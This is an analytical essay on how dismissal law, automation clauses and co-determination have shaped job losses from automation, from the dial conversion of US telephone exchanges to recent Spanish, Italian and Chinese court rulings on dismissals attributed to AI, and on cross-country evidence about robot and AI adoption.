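# Dismissal law, automation clauses and co-determination as limits on AI job displacement: the historical record

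## How rules on job loss affect automation, and how to judge them

An employer that can replace workers with a machine has to decide whether to buy it, what to do with the people who now do the work, and whether to hire anyone after them. In most industrial countries, dismissal laws, terms that unions win in contracts, and workers' legal rights to take part in company decisions can each change the outcome. Dockers, railway firemen, typesetters and bank clerks all worked under such rules while machines took over parts of their jobs. Where these rules exist, they now also affect the use of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a multi-step job with little supervision and so can take over tasks that an employer used to pay a person to do.

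Employment protection law governs when, how and at what cost an employer may dismiss someone. It may require a valid reason, a period of notice, severance pay or a search for another suitable post. These requirements, together with the legal risk and delay, make up the dismissal cost. The US default, at-will employment, is much weaker. It lets an employer dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Discrimination law forbids some reasons, but no general US law forbids dismissing a worker because a machine is cheaper.

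American workers who have more protection than that mostly get it from a union contract. An automation clause is a term in such a contract that sets conditions on new technology, from advance notice to an outright ban. It binds only the employers that signed the contract, usually for a few years at a time. Co-determination, best known from Germany, gives workers a legal right to take part in company decisions, through seats on the board or through a works council. All employees of a workplace elect the works council, which has rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.

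### Where a rule can touch the decision

These rules can affect automation at four points. The first is the purchase of the technology. A contract may require the union's consent before a machine is installed, or a law may require a person at the controls, which removes much of the saving from automation. The second is the dismissal of incumbent workers, those already on the payroll when the technology arrives. The third is hiring, where a rule can oblige the employer to fill posts as people leave, though few rules do this. The fourth is the pay and hours of those who stay, which a rule can set so that they receive part of the saving as higher wages or a shorter week.

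Employment protection law mainly regulates dismissal, and it affects an employer's decision to buy a machine only by making it more expensive to replace workers. Suppose a machine costs $300,000 and replaces five workers who each cost $50,000 a year. It saves $250,000 a year and pays for itself in a little over 14 months. If dismissing each worker costs half a year's pay, the employer pays another $125,000, and the payback period rises to about 20 months. If the machine saved less, the added expense could prevent the purchase. But the employer can avoid that expense by waiting for the five workers to leave and not replacing them. The loss then falls on people who would have been hired later, who have no employment contract under which to claim protection.

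The size of the saving matters too. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces many workers but raises productivity only slightly. It produces little gain for a union to share, however good the union's clause on pay. But a modest dismissal cost is more likely to deter an employer from buying such technology than from buying technology with large savings, and society gives up less output when that happens.

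### Yardsticks, and the trouble with causes

Rules this different need to be judged by the same four measures. Speed of adoption is how quickly employers put a technology into use, compared with similar employers who did not face the rule. The workers' share of the gains includes wages, hours, severance and job guarantees, less whatever the workers gave up to get them. Coverage is who had the protection and who did not, such as contractors, temporary staff and later recruits. Duration is how long the protection lasted. A clause can hold for ten years and then stop applying when the contract expires or the work moves to a firm that never signed it.

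A rule's effects on current workers, future workers and the pace of automation can conflict. A lifetime job guarantee for current workers may speed adoption, since it removes their reason to resist, and still leave nothing for the next generation. Slow adoption keeps people in their jobs but also holds back what the technology would have produced, so it isn't a success in itself.

Judging how a rule changed the speed of automation requires a guess at what would have happened without it, and much of the evidence is weak on this point. Countries with strict dismissal law often differ from others in their wages, unions and mix of industries. High wages alone encourage employers to automate, so a simple comparison could find faster automation in countries with strict law even if the law slowed it. Automation can also lead to stricter rules, because workers press hardest for protection where they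 expect automation.

Famous agreements are also a biased sample. Unions tended to win them where they could stop a port or a newspaper at short notice, and where the employer expected savings large enough to pay for a deal. Historians wrote about the generous and dramatic ones, while workers who asked for the same terms and got nothing left far fewer records. A successful bargain on the docks is therefore weak evidence of what workers such as insurance clerks could obtain. Better evidence comes from comparing similar places that differ mainly in when the machine or the law arrived.

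### A baseline with almost no protection: the telephone operators

The mechanisation of US telephone exchanges between the wars offers such a comparison, in a setting with very few of these rules. Operators, almost all of them women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers make local calls themselves with a rotary dial. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used census records, company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to trace what happened to the women. Their main employer, AT&T, was the largest employer in the country by the early 1920s, and operators made up around half of its workforce. Company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions by then, so little prevented the company from dismissing staff.

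Each cutover to dial took only minutes, and its date was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross focused on 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover by the 1940 census. They compared successive groups of young women before and after the change. Larger cities automated earlier, so they allowed for separate trends in cities of different sizes. They also checked that employment had been moving in parallel before dial arrived.

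The number of young operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. That removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T recruited. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Because turnover was high, several times more women missed a first job this way than there were jobs lost.

Women already working as operators were harder to track, since most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had built on a public genealogy site to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a cutover. Ten years later, operators whose city had a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third in the share who stayed in the job.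 Those over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who kept working, a cutover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

A 1933 government survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross also describe, found that of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less. The companies voluntarily asked local businesses to help find work for the women, who had little other protection.

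The women who came of age afterwards fared better. Their employment rate did not measurably change. Secretarial and restaurant work grew by roughly enough to replace the lost operator jobs, and much of the secretarial growth came in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. The youngest women more often ended up in restaurants, at lower pay. These results are encouraging but imprecise. The margin of error on the employment rate is about as large as the loss of operator jobs, and the wage data cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall after a cutover, so recovery seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire.

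A strict dismissal law would probably have left most of the operator job losses at AT&T in place. The company's own memos put operator turnover at up to 40% a year, and preparing an exchange took two to three years. At 40% turnover, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff would lose 64% of its operators in two years without dismissing anyone, though it would need temporary workers to keep the switchboards running until the cutover. The law would have helped the long-serving women who were least likely to leave on their own, and whom automation hurt most.

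Automation can be slow even without strict dismissal law. If the United States had had such law in 1920, it could easily have been blamed for AT&T's slow move to mechanical switching. An inventor had produced a mechanical switch by 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, and the last exchange was converted in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to how the business was organized. AT&T's billing, buildings, prices and numbering had developed around switching by hand, and all of them had to change together. In their model, automating one central task lowers the cost of each activity by α/2 but forfeits β, the benefit of having connected tasks run on the same technology. If β is greater than α/2, automating that task alone does not pay, however cheap the machine is. Even after AT&T had adapted, dial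 service was profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved.

The selection problem also arises here. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were almost 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, even after Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population, income and other differences. They give this little weight as evidence that unions provoke automation, because the independent unions had disappeared by the early 1920s and the link is weaker or absent in some versions of the analysis.

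Customers gained little from the switch to dial. Telephone rates usually rose afterward, and the dial saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. For the wider economy this looks close to so-so automation, although AT&T avoided a steep rise in costs. The network was growing so fast that national totals long obscured the displacement in cities that had already switched. The number of AT&T operators peaked only in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000, according to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an entry in an engineering history wiki.

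### How much job loss employers attribute to AI

For the current wave, the most widely quoted US figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, down 41% on the year before. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to a summary of the same count on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025) gives the figure for the same months of 2025 as 54,694, less than 5% of that year's total. Cuts attributed to AI have risen steeply while total announced cuts have fallen. The monthly AI figures vary widely, with 38,579 in May (CME Group, 2026), roughly 1,300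 in October and 20,992 in November.

The count relies on employers' own explanations and could be too high. A company with weak sales may prefer to cite AI, since investors tend to like efficiency more than falling demand. Announced cuts are also only plans. CME Group advises caution partly because the count does not separate cuts due soon from later ones. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced reductions in its product-supply workforce that run to 2030.

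They could equally be too low. An employer worried about bad publicity can cite restructuring or economic conditions instead of AI, which is one reason some lawmakers want official layoff notices to disclose AI's role. Small layoffs often go unannounced. A larger omission is jobs that employers never fill, including the white-collar hires that appear to be missing from the US economy since the pandemic. A count like this would have missed much of what happened to the telephone operators, because most of the women who lost out had never worked for the telephone company.

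## When an employer may dismiss a worker whose job a machine has taken

In the US, where employment is at will by default, an insurance company that starts using an AI agent to process routine claims can usually dismiss a clerk who used to process them. Montana instead requires good cause for dismissal after a probation period, but a legitimate business reason counts as good cause.

In Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Japan and China, a worker dismissed because a machine has taken her job can challenge the dismissal. It is an economic dismissal, meaning that the reason lies in the business rather than in the worker's conduct or ability, and the employer must justify it step by step.

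### What a court checks

A court first examines the employer's reason for the dismissal. French law lists technological change as a separate ground, so even a profitable company can rely on it. Spanish law accepts "technical causes", meaning changes in the means or instruments of production. German law requires "urgent operational requirements", but German courts accept a decision to automate unless it is plainly irrational or arbitrary. Japanese courts are more demanding. They ask whether the company needed to cut staff, and a financially healthy company that only wanted to save money could have trouble showing that.

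An employer with a good reason for buying software must also show that most of a clerk's work has gone before dismissing her. Colleagues can absorb some remaining tasks, but if the AI agent handles only a tenth of her claims, her post still exists. Both of the Spanish employers described below failed to show that most of the work had gone.

Many countries also impose a redeployment duty, which requires the employer to look for another suitable post before dismissing a worker. In Germany the search covers vacancies throughout the company, including jobs the worker could do after reasonable retraining. In France it extends to other companies in the same group within the country. Spain has no general redeployment duty, and its Supreme Court has held that an employer need not move surplus workers from one unit to another that already has enough staff. The duty protects workers less when vacancies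 are few, and a company that has stopped hiring office staff because of AI may have none to offer.

If several clerks do the same job, the employer may also have to choose fairly which of them to dismiss. German employers must weigh length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. A German court can accept that one job had to be cut and still find that the employer dismissed the wrong person. French employers apply similar criteria but can also count professional skill. Such rules help older, long-serving workers, the group that fared worst among the displaced telephone operators, and shift dismissals to younger colleagues.

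The last step is the remedy, where the differences between countries are largest.

| Country | Can automation justify dismissing one worker? | Must the employer look for another post? | What the worker gets if the dismissal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No reason needed | No | Nothing, unless the employer broke a contract or a specific law |
| Germany | Yes, unless the decision is arbitrary | Yes, throughout the company | The job back in law, but usually a cash settlement in practice |
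| France | Yes, as a separate ground | Yes, including group companies in France | Usually damages, on a scale that reaches 20 months' pay |
| Spain | Yes, as a technical cause | No general duty | Reinstatement or money, normally at the employer's choice |
| Italy | Yes, even without a crisis | Yes, including lower-ranked work | Reinstatement if the stated reason was untrue, otherwise usually money |
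| Japan | Only if the company needed to cut staff | Yes, as part of its efforts to avoid dismissals | The job back, with back pay |
| China | Recent published rulings say no | It must try to agree on new contract terms | Reinstatement if still possible, or double severance |

These rules mainly protect permanent staff. Germany exempts most workplaces with ten or fewer employees from its general dismissal law, and Italy gives weaker remedies to workers dismissed by small firms. An employer can usually let a temporary contract expire without having to prove that a machine has taken the worker's job.

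### Two Spanish employers that could not prove their case

The best-known automation case comes from Gran Canaria. In December 2018 Lopesan Hotel Management licensed a bot, a program that carries out repetitive office tasks. Three months later the company dismissed an accounts clerk who had worked there since 2006. The bot sent reminders about unpaid bills and matched incoming payments to invoices, running overnight and all weekend. In the dismissal letter, the company said the bot cost €12,900 a year, against €28,412 for the clerk, and cut the time needed to chase a client's bills from 15 minutes to 55 seconds. It also said the bot had taken over 70% of the two tasks.

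The local labour court, the Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria (2019), found the dismissal unfair because the company had not proved its claims. The bot handled only 7 of about 500 clients. They were the largest clients, but the company produced no record of how much of the clerk's time they had taken. The judge noted that the share of work removed could be 50%, 40% or even 1.4% (7 divided by 500). The timings came from a consultant's slides, without the underlying data.

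The company had also cited a coming slump in tourism. Its evidence was mostly surveys of business opinion and forecasts for scheduled flights, although its biggest clients were tour operators that flew their customers in on charter flights.

In what he called a digression, the judge then discussed severance. Spanish employers pay less for a justified economic dismissal than for an unfair one, and he regarded the lower rate as a privilege for companies in some kind of difficulty. He cited forecasts to argue that automation would destroy at least 35% of jobs, and reasoned that such a common cause could not be exceptional. He also distinguished changing a worker's tools, as when a photographer moves from film to digital, from having the tool do the work alone. On this view, a company without problems cannot use automation to justify a dismissal merely to cut costs.

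The digression made the case famous, but it is weak authority. The judge relied on a dissent in a 2006 Supreme Court case about outsourcing. The majority in that case had accepted better efficiency as a sufficient reason for dismissal, and a 2012 reform then removed the words that required a proven need to cut the post. Jurado Segovia (2020), in *Robotización/automatización y despido objetivo por causas técnicas (Art. 52 c ET)*, argues that the judge's reading fits neither the letter nor the spirit of the current statute. He also doubts that the problem was new. Spain's regional high courts, which hear appeals from labour courts, had already upheld dismissals based on a machine that sorted vegetables by colour and shape (2002) and a system that sent surveyors' measurements straight to the company's computers (2009).

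Later high-court rulings on automation have depended on what the employer could prove. Two weeks after the Las Palmas judgment, a company that had replaced three printing machines with two and dismissed nine workers lost in the Madrid high court because it had not shown that it needed fewer people. In 2022 the Catalan high court upheld the dismissal of a man whose labelling and packing work a machine had taken over.

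The Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Canarias' *Sentencia 325/2021* (2021) comes closest to supporting the digression. It held that business convenience alone cannot justify an economic dismissal, but the case was about a clothes shop whose lease had ended. The Supreme Court generally gives employers more discretion. Judges must check that the cause is real and that the dismissal is a reasonable response to it, without asking whether it was the best one.

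A more recent case shows that an employer's account of its technology can differ greatly from how the technology is used. GHI Hornos Industriales, a furnace maker near Bilbao, dismissed a draughtsman in October 2025. It told him that new design software did his work in less than half the time, and that three licences cost €4,725 a year, compared with his salary of €29,871. According to the Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao's *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026), a colleague who had been with the company since 1998 testified that she had been trained in the software but had never worked with it. The head of mechanical engineering first said that the software replaced draughtsmen, then that the company had tested it and later used AI instead. The company's report on that use of AI dated from June 2026, eight months after the dismissal.

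The judge also had an internal document from August 2025, when the company began preparing the dismissals. In it, the company mentioned AI-assisted design tools but also wrote that it was not counting on the workers concerned because of their "characteristics and attitudes". She found that the company had not proved its technical reason for the dismissals, and the document suggests that AI was at least partly a pretext. Still, the posts did disappear, since the company dismissed four draughtsmen in all and hired no new ones afterwards. The company can appeal the ruling.

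Both employers could afford to lose. Lopesan could take the clerk back or pay her €28,305, less what it had already paid. A justified dismissal would have cost about €14,700, at the statutory rate of 20 days' pay per year of service. Losing added roughly €13,600, which was less than a year's saving on the company's own figures, even if the bot replaced only her. The furnace maker could reinstate the draughtsman with back pay or pay another €5,878 on top of the €6,453 it had paid at the start. It had offered €4,194 to settle on the day of the dismissal, so fighting and losing cost it about €1,700 more, plus legal fees.

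Spain's Supreme Court confirmed in July 2025 that courts may not add to the statutory compensation because of a worker's particular circumstances, El Cronista reported. When a Spanish court rejects automation as grounds for a dismissal, the main effect is therefore that the employer pays more to dismiss the worker.

### Rome: a real crisis, and some AI

In November 2025 the Tribunal of Rome upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer at a cybersecurity company. Bellini and Nigro (2026) report in *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale* that American investment in the company had stopped, its landlord was evicting it for unpaid rent, and it had opened a formal procedure for negotiating with creditors. The company cut departments that did not make its products, including design. The designer's manager took over part of her work with the help of AI, and the company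 dropped other tasks.

She argued that her job still existed because colleagues did some of it. Italian law doesn't require every task to disappear. The employer must show that it abolished the post as part of a genuine reorganisation, that the reorganisation caused the dismissal, and that it had no other suitable work for the worker. Lower-ranked work counts if it falls within the worker's existing skills. The company had no vacancies, and its remaining jobs required different skills, so she lost on this point too.

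In Bellini and Nigro's account, the manager used AI to do the design work better, faster and more cheaply, but the judge gave this no special legal weight. MediaLaws' *AI-Driven Dismissal* gives AI an even smaller role in the case and stresses that the ruling creates no general right to dismiss people in order to introduce AI.

Italian employers may not need such a right. Bellini and Nigro point to decisions since 2016 in which Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, allowed economic dismissals aimed at efficiency or higher profits, even without a financial crisis. A healthy company that replaced the same designer with AI could also have won, provided it proved the reorganisation and had no other post for her. The documented crisis made the Rome case easy to decide, so we can infer less from it about profitable employers.

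### China has not banned AI layoffs

Two Chinese cases had the opposite outcome. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authority published the case of a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009 (summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026). In 2024 his employer switched to AI-driven collection, closed his department and ended his contract. The employer relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms.

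An arbitration panel ruled for the worker, and two courts agreed. They read the clause as covering events an employer can neither foresee nor control. Adopting AI was the company's own decision, and technological change was an ordinary business risk. The company also failed to prove that it had discussed new terms with him. It owed him double the statutory severance. At the usual rate of one month's pay per year of service, that is roughly 31 months' pay, unless his wage was above the legal cap.

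The Hangzhou case, published in April 2026, received far more attention. The worker, identified by the court only as Zhou, checked the answers of large language models at a technology company. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that he earned 300,000 yuan (about $43,900) a year. When the company decided that AI could do his job, it offered him a lower position at 40% less pay. He refused, and it dismissed him. He won in arbitration, in the district court and finally in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. The judges held that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty, that it could have continued the contract, and that the pay cut was too large for the offer to be reasonable.

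The Chinese courts decided that an employer cannot treat its own adoption of AI as a change in objective circumstances under Article 40(3), and so cannot use that provision to end an individual contract at the ordinary cost. News reports tended to present this narrower rule as a general prohibition, as in the headlines *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) and *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (Caixin Global, 2026).

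Employers can still end contracts in other ways. Under Article 36, the employer and worker can agree to end the contract, and the employer owes severance if it proposed the agreement. The Beijing and Hangzhou rulings probably make these agreements more expensive, since a worker who refuses can now credibly threaten to claim double severance. An employer can also let a first fixed-term contract expire. Article 41 lists major technological innovation among the grounds for redundancies. It applies when a company needs to cut at least 20 people or 10% of its workforce, has already tried changing contracts, and has followed a consultation and reporting procedure.

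Under the courts' reasoning, a company with 1,000 employees cannot dismiss one data collector because of AI under Article 40(3), but oddly it may be able to dismiss 20 under Article 41. Employers also have a textual argument against the rulings. Article 41 names technological innovation and then refers to "other" major changes in objective economic circumstances, which suggests that innovation can itself be such a change. The published accounts of the two cases include no response to this argument.

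The rulings' authority is limited too. According to MediaLaws, the Hangzhou court published its decision in a collection of "typical cases", which Chinese courts use to guide later judgments. The widely quoted principle that workers should not bear the costs of technological change alone comes from the accompanying commentary, not the holding. Typical cases do not bind courts elsewhere in China, though a principle endorsed by courts in two major cities is likely to influence them.

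The Hangzhou decision also leaves open whether Zhou's employer could have dismissed him under Article 40(3) if he had refused comparable work at the same pay. The court's main reasoning suggests that it could not, because adopting AI would still have been the company's own choice.

### Should courts judge the decision to automate?

Both the Las Palmas judge and the Chinese courts looked at who created the surplus of labour. In an ordinary downturn, the employer loses orders and cuts jobs as a result. When a profitable company automates, it chooses the change and keeps the saving, while the worker bears most of the loss. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla*, asks whether freely chosen automation creates a distinct imbalance that deserves its own test. If so, a court that checks only whether the reorganisation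 is genuine misses the main issue.

 

The strongest objections to such a test are practical. Judges know less than managers about which technology a business needs. A strict test would also treat similar decisions differently. Spanish courts can accept outsourcing as a ground for dismissal, so Lopesan might have been allowed to dismiss the same clerk if it had outsourced the work to a firm using the same bot. And if competitors automate but a company cannot, its remaining workers may lose their jobs.

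The importance of the legal test depends on the remedy. In Japan or Germany, where a worker who wins is legally entitled to the job, a court that rejected automation as a reason for dismissal could in principle block the replacement. Where the worker usually receives money instead, as in Spain, the same ruling only makes the replacement more expensive. Legislators could do that more predictably by raising severance for automation dismissals. Igartua Miró (2021) considers this option, alongside a new reading of "technical cause", in *Una primera aproximación a la “sustitución” tecnológica como causa de extinción*. Higher severance would give workers a share of the saving without requiring a judge to decide which software a company should buy. That seems the better option when the employer is profitable, though it would be a heavy expense for one that automates to survive.

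Checking only whether the employer's reason is genuine has caught real abuses, and it decided both Spanish cases. But it mostly catches employers who dismiss too early or keep poor records. Lopesan lost because it could not say how much of the clerk's work the bot had taken. A company whose AI agents log every completed task could answer that question quickly. Bellini and Nigro expect employers to submit prompts and outputs to show that a system now does what the worker did.

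Neither approach helps people who have not yet been hired. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate whose internship at an AI startup left her afraid that AI would replace her. Employers could respond to the Hangzhou ruling by keeping their current staff and recruiting fewer graduates like her.

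## Whether dismissal costs slow automation

A Spanish employer that loses in court over an automation dismissal usually pays more money and keeps the machine. Whether the prospect of that payment affects its plans depends on how much the machine saves. Ignoring interest, replacing a worker pays for itself after

(k + F) / s years

where s is the yearly saving per job, k is the set-up cost per job and F is the dismissal cost.

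The cost of restructuring differs widely between countries. In *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), Erik Canton, an economist at the European Commission, puts it at about 2.6 years' pay for each worker affected in the Netherlands. Canton drew partly on *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025), for which Coatanlem and Coste collected 250 restructuring plans from large firms. They found costs of 31 months' pay in Germany, 7 months in the United States and 2 to 3 months in Denmark and Switzerland.

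The table applies these figures to a worker paid 60,000 a year, with no set-up cost. It compares a machine that saves 6,000 a year with an AI agent that saves 48,000.

| Dismissal cost | Payback, machine saving 6,000 a year | Payback, AI agent saving 48,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months' pay (15,000), roughly the Danish level | 2.5 years | About 4 months |
| 7 months' pay (35,000), the US level | 5.8 years | About 9 months |
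| 2.6 years' pay (156,000), the Dutch and German level | 26 years | 3.25 years |

The machine is an example of so-so automation because it takes over the whole job but saves only a tenth of the worker's pay. At the Dutch level of dismissal costs, it would probably wear out before it paid for itself. The AI agent is still a good investment at that level, though it takes much longer to pay for itself than in Denmark.

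Cheaper AI shortens the payback period only up to a point, because the employer still has to recover the dismissal cost. Even if an agent cost nothing and saved the full 60,000 a year, the Dutch employer would need 2.6 years to recover that cost, unless the agent also brought in new revenue.

The employer can also wait for the worker to leave. Someone with a 10% chance of leaving each year will stay for another ten years on average, so dismissing her now gains the employer about ten years of savings. With the so-so machine, those savings come to 60,000, far less than the 156,000 it would cost to dismiss her, so the employer does better to wait. The AI agent would save 480,000, enough to make immediate dismissal the better choice. High dismissal costs can therefore lead employers to replace workers with so-so machines only as they leave, but they won't protect a job that an agent can do for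 a fifth of the pay.

The 2.6-year figure may well overstate the cost of replacing a single clerk, because it reflects large restructurings. The Gran Canaria hotel company owed its clerk about one year's pay, even after losing in court.

### Why strict law might speed automation up

The formula assumes that someone already holds the job. If the job is vacant, the dismissal cost counts against hiring a person instead of using a machine, because the employer may have to pay it later. Strict dismissal law could therefore slow the replacement of current staff while encouraging employers to use machines for new work.

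Economists have theories for both effects. In *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind argue that strict employment protection laws lead firms to prefer safer technology from the start, because new technology often fails and the laws make it expensive to shed workers when it does. They found that innovative, high-risk industries were relatively smaller in countries with such laws.

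The opposing theory is about bargaining. Once a firm has paid for equipment that it can't resell, its workers can demand higher wages, because the firm loses its investment if they stop work. Economists call this hold-up. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, models the wage with an equation that simplifies to

w = β[R − C(1 − σ)]

Here R is the revenue that a worker and her equipment bring in, C is the cost of the equipment, and σ is the share of that cost the firm would lose if production stopped. The workers' bargaining power is β, a number between 0 and 1.

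Suppose that revenue is 100, the equipment costs 60 and β is one half. If the firm could recover the full cost of the equipment, the wage would be half of 40, or 20, and the firm would make a profit of 20. If it could recover nothing, the wage would be half of 100, or 50, and the firm would lose 10. A firm that foresees this can invest less in equipment that needs workers, and it can avoid the bargaining by buying robots that do the work without them. Dismissal law adds to the workers' bargaining power because the employer can't easily replace people who hold out for higher wages.

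Both theories could be right about different workplaces. Hold-up should matter most in a car plant full of specialised presses. Clerks in an insurance office have less of this bargaining power because the office uses mainly general-purpose computers and rented space, although they may have some if nobody else knows how the claims system works.

### Robots in strict and lenient countries

*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) covers 18 European countries and the United States from 2006 to 2016. It compares an index of how strictly each country's law limited dismissals at the start of the period with the number of robots the country added in farming, mining, manufacturing and water supply, relative to the number of workers in 2006.

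Countries with stricter dismissal law generally added fewer robots. The link was weaker in industries that used a lot of capital relative to their sales, and disappeared in the most capital-intensive ones. This fits both the theory that dismissal costs discouraged robot adoption in general and the theory that fear of hold-up encouraged it where firms had the most equipment at stake.

Only rules that restrict the dismissal itself, not rules about procedure, showed a significant link with robot adoption. If this is right, requiring more steps before a dismissal has little effect on an employer's investment in robots.

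The main weakness is that dismissal law barely changed within countries over the decade, so the result comes from comparing different countries. Traverso and colleagues controlled for income, education, age structure, industry and legal tradition, but countries such as Portugal and Denmark also differ in other ways.

Presidente's result seems to contradict theirs. Using data on 35 OECD countries and 18 industries from 1993 to 2015, he found that stronger labour institutions were associated with more robots in industries where firms could recover little of their investment. In industries one standard deviation above the average on this measure, the difference was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 extra new robots per thousand employees each year. He found this link for constitutional labour rights, the strength of employee representation and the share of workers covered by union agreements, but not for the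 share of workers who belonged to a union.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Presidente's method removes each country's average in each year, so it shows only which industries bought relatively more robots, not whether countries with strong labour institutions bought more overall. The two studies broadly agree on which industries bought relatively more. Presidente also did not measure dismissal law in this study, and he cautions that the link is not necessarily causal.

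*Labor Services At Will*, an earlier working paper (Presidente 2017), does examine dismissal law. It covers 14 OECD countries from 1993 to 2013 and uses differences in when they changed their laws. Presidente argues that a firm can switch off a robot in a slump, but under strict law it may have to go on paying workers it doesn't need. Consistent with this, stricter law was associated with more robots in industries whose output was hard to forecast. After Finland tightened its rules in 2001, for example, robot use rose more in its most volatile industries than in its other industries, compared with Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Apart from this link with volatility, he found no significant effect of strictness.

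Weak protection against dismissal did not make the United States a leader in robots, just as it had not in dial telephones. In 2013, the US car industry used about 20 fewer robots per thousand employees than Germany's or Spain's, according to Presidente's 2022 paper. Dismissal costs are one influence among several, and their effect on robot use seems to depend heavily on the industry.

### AI in strict and lenient countries

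Canton studied AI directly, combining a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere with an OECD index of how strictly each country regulates collective dismissals. His regressions use 12,096 firms and control for productivity, industry, size, exports and access to skilled staff. A one-unit increase in the index was associated with a 9.5 percentage point lower probability of using AI (a coefficient of −0.095). For cloud computing, the coefficient was −0.019 and not statistically significant.

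Canton suggests that AI requires firms to reorganise work, retrain people and sometimes cut jobs, whereas they can adopt cloud computing without much change to anyone's role. But his result for digital security doesn't fit this explanation. Security software shouldn't require much reorganisation either, yet its coefficient was −0.099, slightly larger than the one for AI. Strict dismissal law is unlikely to stop a firm from protecting its computers. Something else about countries with strict laws, such as weaker management or tighter budgets, may explain both results. If so, the AI coefficient overstates the effect of the law.

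Canton's comparison of firms is more persuasive. AI use rises with firm size everywhere, but more steeply in countries with looser dismissal law. Among small and medium-sized firms, AI use varies much less between countries. We would expect this pattern if dismissal costs deterred employers with large workforces. Start-ups were 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI, and fast-growing "scale-ups" were 3 points more likely. Start-ups have few staff to dismiss, but many were also founded to sell products built on AI.

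Canton (2026), in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, models how dismissal costs could slow automation. In the model, restructuring costs raise the productivity a firm needs for adopting a technology to be worthwhile. If these costs grow with firm size, even a very productive large firm may decide not to adopt the technology, while new firms enter the market already using it.

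In that case the law may only delay job losses. A large insurer might keep its claims clerks because dismissing them costs too much, but if a start-up with ten employees and many AI agents takes the insurer's customers as it grows, the clerks will still lose their jobs.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, dealt better with differences between countries by comparing industries within the same country, which removes national traits that affect all industries alike. They studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025, and expected strict employment protection law to matter most in industries where US data show high job turnover. In those industries, strict law was associated with less use of AI (a coefficient of −0.492) and with fewer firms using at least three kinds of AI (−0.541), with all variables measured in standard deviations. It had no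 significant association with the share of firms using no AI. Strict law may therefore limit how widely a firm uses AI without stopping it from trying the technology.

This result is puzzling, since employers in high-turnover industries can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Cette and colleagues reason that such industries need to adjust their workforces more often and so encounter the rules more often. But their index also covers the rules on temporary contracts, so the result may have little to do with dismissal.

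These surveys measure the use of AI, which is a poor guide to how many workers it replaced. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* that AI in European firms had so far raised output per worker rather than replaced labour. If so, lower adoption in strict countries mostly means that workers there have gone without a useful tool. The surveys also end in 2025, and much of the AI they cover, such as text mining and speech recognition, could not take over a whole job. We can therefore learn little from them about how an employer would respond to an AI agent that could.

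### What happened when the law changed

Changes in the law provide a better test than differences between countries. From the 1970s onwards, courts in many US states created exceptions to at-will employment, but at different times. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler (2007) used these differences in timing to study how wrongful-discharge laws affected firms. According to Traverso and colleagues' summary of the results, capital per worker rose where workers gained protection, while there were signs of a fall in total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

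The rise in capital per worker suggests that some firms bought equipment instead of hiring. It doesn't prove that they automated, because capital includes delivery vans as well as robots. Related work by Autor linked the same laws to more outsourcing, which also lets firms avoid hiring employees they may later need to dismiss.

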